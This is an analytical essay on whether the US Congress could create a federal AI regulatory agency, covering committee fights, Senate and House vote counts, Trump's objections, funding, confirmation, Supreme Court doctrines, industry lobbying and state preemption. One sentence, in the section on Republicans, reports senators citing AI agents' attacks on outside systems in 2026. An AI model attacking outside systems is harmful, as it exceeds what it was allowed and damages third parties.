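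Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request two weeks later. He argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that informal working groups can teach members about AI but cannot provide years of oversight, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. He said the new committee would "complement, not displace" existing ones, but his letter did not define its jurisdiction.

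The idea of a committee on AI became part of a leadership contest in November, when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had endorsed neither, wrote to both, asking for a plan on AI from the first day and proposing a select committee. He said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything" since Schumer's 2023 forums. Van Hollen told reporters he supported a joint committee, with members from both chambers.

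Others were less enthusiastic, according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Bernie Sanders, who is also expected to become a committee chair, did not immediately endorse the idea either, although he has proposed a whole department for AI.

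Cruz's objection is strong against a panel that would take over writing AI bills, but much weaker against the panel Luján described, which could only make recommendations. That panel would still have to send any bill to create an agency to the existing committees.

The House solved this problem in June 2002 by creating a select committee to assemble the homeland security bill. The standing committees had a few weeks to submit their recommendations, and the House passed the bill five weeks after creating the select committee. But the majority leader chaired that committee, and the president wanted the bill.

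In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who will become speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October. By November some incoming chairs were lobbying against it.

Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 on December 1. Lau and colleagues report that he has not said whether he supports a new committee, and the Associated Press found the question still undecided three days later. His spokeswoman had said in November that he was working closely with the incoming chairs on an AI agenda. This suggests he will leave AI to them, though he could create a panel that only coordinates their work.

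### Counting the votes

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including independents who vote with them. Under the chamber's rules, 41 senators can block most legislation, according to Vanguard's *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader despite leftist challenge* (2026). In the House, Democrats had won at least 259 seats and Republicans 173 by December 1, with three undecided. The comparison below assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

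| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | 28 to 31, depending on the three open seats |

Four Republicans are about one in eleven of the party's senators, and an override would need one in four. Each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. Some Democrats probably would vote no, because the party includes supporters of Sanders's ban on superintelligence and members who mainly want American companies to stay ahead.

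Democrats could change the 60-vote rule with a simple majority. Van Hollen was open to changing the rules to help pass his party's priorities, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Democrats could also avoid the 60-vote rule by using reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority. *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026) reports that Schumer said he would use reconciliation if Republicans would not cooperate.

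Reconciliation could fund AI testers, but it is a poor way to create a regulator. A senator can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a power to stop dangerous models would probably be open to that objection. The president can veto a reconciliation bill, just as he can veto an ordinary one.

Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, his veto of the annual defence authorisation act, which members of both parties considered essential. Attaching an AI agency to a future defence bill would make the agency harder for Trump to veto, but the committees that write the bill would have to agree, and opponents could refuse to vote for it unless the agency was removed.

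### Why Trump objects

Trump asked in a social media post on September 14 when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He wrote that China would do nothing to hinder AI, and that Google was considering a large plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He expects AI and data centres to drive more economic growth than oil or the internet did.

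A licence that delayed every American model by six months would give Chinese companies that time to catch up, and Americans would be no safer from models trained abroad. This is a strong argument against a broad licensing system, but a much weaker one against inspecting a few companies' test environments. Trump's suspicion of the companies' motives is also reasonable, since large firms sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. But a danger can be real even if companies exaggerate it for their own benefit.

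He does not oppose every safeguard. He has said he favours kill switches, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. In March his White House asked Congress for laws to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with this list. The Associated Press's summary of the list does not include a new agency.

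Trump may also be open to a bargain. After Schumer's victory, he said Democratic senators had called him about health care and other subjects, and that "we want to make deals too". His administration restricted two Anthropic models in June without a new law, so he seems to object more to permanent duties on companies than to government power over them. An agency whose head he could dismiss would add to that power.

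For the same reason, Democrats may hesitate to create one now. A Trump appointee would run any agency that opened in 2028, and even if Congress overrode Trump's veto, it could not make him choose someone who believed in the job. Unless Trump changes his mind, the US seems unlikely to have a working agency before the next president takes office in January 2029.

### What might win over Republicans

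Voters may put more pressure on Republicans than Democrats can. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local or state ballot measures restricting data centres. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on who should test frontier models. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, which is more relevant but still weak evidence of support for an agency.

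The incidents of 2026 have already influenced some members. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their testing bill, writing that AI agents' attacks on outside systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. Hawley has supported an independent licensing body before, so he could be one of the four Republicans. Cruz says he wants common ground on catastrophic risk, but a senator can support compulsory testing while opposing a new agency to run it.

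Solender points out that crises often bring the parties together, as in 2021 and 2022, when Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. But President Biden wanted all three, so they are better evidence that a bill can get 60 votes in the Senate than that it can survive a veto.

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write and advance bills. It might build support for a modest law, but it probably includes far fewer Republicans than would be needed to override a veto.

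### Money and a confirmed head

Even after a bill became law, the agency would need a yearly appropriation, which also normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it often passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending and generally bars agencies from starting new activities. An agency created in the summer could therefore be legally required to inspect companies in October without having the money to hire inspectors.

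To avoid this, the founding law could include the first year's money. It could also let the agency charge developers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges the companies it licenses. If five developers shared a budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The law would have to let the agency spend the fees without another appropriation, or Congress would still control the agency's budget through the yearly vote.

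Congress could also fund the agency permanently, as it does the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose funding the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. The bureau gets its money only when its director requests it, and one director did not. Congress could avoid this problem by ordering the Treasury to transfer a fixed sum on a fixed date. Lofgren wants laws that are "more prescriptive" about spending because science agencies appear to be withholding money that Congress told them to spend, though enforcing even a precise law might take a lawsuit.

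Senate confirmation could cause another delay. A simple majority can confirm or reject a nominee, so Democrats would not need Republican votes, but they could not choose the nominee. If Trump nominated nobody, an agency whose powers belonged only to a confirmed head might be unable to act. The FRONTIER Act's July text avoided this by letting the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary. Faisal reports that the act's revised outline would have the Senate confirm the head of the AI office, which would give senators more control but make a vacancy more likely.

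A law could reduce this risk by giving the agency's powers to an official the Senate has already confirmed, who would hold them until the new head takes office. It should also set the date when companies' duties begin, so that companies must report incidents even if the Senate has not confirmed anyone to run the agency.

### Writing a law for the courts

Any company the agency restricted could sue, and recent Supreme Court decisions would help the company. One of them, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, though judges can still consider an agency's expertise.

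The case began with a rule that made herring fishermen pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The statute allowed observers but did not clearly make this group of fishermen pay for them. An AI law that puts auditors inside laboratories could face the same problem. If Congress wants developers to pay the auditors and let them read records of internal tests, it should put both duties in the statute.

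The Court also recognised that Congress can explicitly leave a decision to an agency. Suppose a law covers any model that "could cause a catastrophe", and the agency applies it to a small model trained on data about viruses. A judge might decide that the phrase covers only larger, general-purpose models. If the law instead told the agency to define covered models by regulation, and listed the capabilities it had to consider, the judge would mainly check whether the agency had stayed within those limits and given good reasons.

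The major questions doctrine applies when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear permission from Congress to make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources across the electricity system. An old, general provision was not enough. An order to stop training every model above a certain size would probably also raise a major question, and a general duty to "protect the public from AI" might not authorize it. The law should therefore expressly allow the agency to stop training, release and internal use, and state the conditions for each.

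A precisely written law could satisfy both doctrines, but it would be harder to pass. Members who disagree can vote for the same vague text, but they would have to take a position on an explicit power to halt training.

An AI agency's power to impose fines would also need careful design. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine someone for fraud, because the accused had a right to a jury. An AI agency could avoid a similar challenge by suing for fines in federal court, though this would take longer.

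After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a clause protecting the agency's leaders from dismissal would probably be void. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that "chaos will follow", and Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger said the majority's language could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees, according to the ABA Journal.

However, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress may protect officials who exercise no executive power from removal. A drafter could therefore separate some of the agency's research from its powers. An office within Congress, like the old Office of Technology Assessment, could study incidents without answering to the president, who could not stop it from publishing unwelcome findings. It could not order a company to change anything, and it might depend on congressional subpoenas for records.

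Procedures can give the agency some of the protection that job security no longer can. Congress can require written findings, publication deadlines and quick court review, which would make it harder for a president to order an unjustified restriction. These requirements would do less to stop a president who wanted the agency to do nothing, because courts are usually reluctant to tell an agency which companies to investigate.

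### Industry money

AI companies and investors have spent heavily to influence elections to Congress, which would vote on a new agency. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with $100 million. It spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, when he ran in a congressional primary in 2026. That spending could also influence members of Congress who receive none of the group's money, because they may fear being opposed in the same way.

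Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that the five Democrats on the party's House AI commission received unusually large support from people and groups linked to the industry. They include Lofgren and Frank Pallone, who is likely to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee. Ron Conway, a technology investor, and his wife gave $58,000 to Lofgren's campaign and an affiliated fund, though she represents a safe seat. The donations give the industry access but don't prove that it gets the policy it wants. Leading the Future endorsed Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the commission, who later introduced the bill for mandatory NSA reviews.

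AI companies also disagree with each other about regulation. Anthropic often supports stricter rules than its competitors do, and the Wall Street Journal found that political groups on different sides had sometimes offset each other's efforts. Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently supported letting independent watchdogs assess how their companies develop AI, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). This makes some federal law more likely, because members of Congress can no longer assume that every leading company will oppose it.

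Companies can ask for regulation in public while resisting its details in private, as the Wall Street Journal reports OpenAI and others have done with rules they considered too burdensome. A company can also support outside assessments without supporting an agency that can stop a release. Some companies may want a federal law mainly because it could replace state laws.

### Who gets to override the states

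Congress has already fought twice over blocking state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, then cut the period to five years and tied the proposal to federal broadband grants. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1 (Lima-Strong 2025, *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). House Republicans tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who will become the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate in January, called that attempt "a poison pill".

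Companies fairly complain that different state audit and reporting rules could make a developer repeat the same work many times, since it releases the same model in every state. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI is affiliated with Leading the Future, counted about 1,200 state AI proposals and laws in Semafor's *Debatable*. His figure overstates the burden because proposals aren't binding and many state laws cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes.

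States' defenders reply that states acted while Congress did not. Some of these defenders are conservatives who point to Texas, Florida and Utah, so the dispute is not simply between the two parties. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wanted a national minimum that states could exceed. Democrats gained six governorships in November and will hold 30. The more laws states pass, the harder companies will press Congress to override them.

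An agency bill that overrides state laws could attract the four Republican senators and some of the industry, and Trump might be less likely to veto it because his administration wants a single national standard. But it could also lose Democrats who do not trust an agency under Trump's control to replace what states already enforce. The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to satisfy both sides, since Obernolte, its Republican co-author, has not signed on to Trahan's changes, which would let stronger state laws stand.

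As a compromise, the federal law could override state rules only on subjects the agency regulates, and only once the agency's rules are in force. If the agency later stopped enforcing its rules, the state rules would apply again. This would give Democrats some protection against a president who shut the agency down, and give companies a reason to want it to keep working. But companies could not be sure which rules would apply after the next election, and that uncertainty is a large part of what they want Congress to remove.
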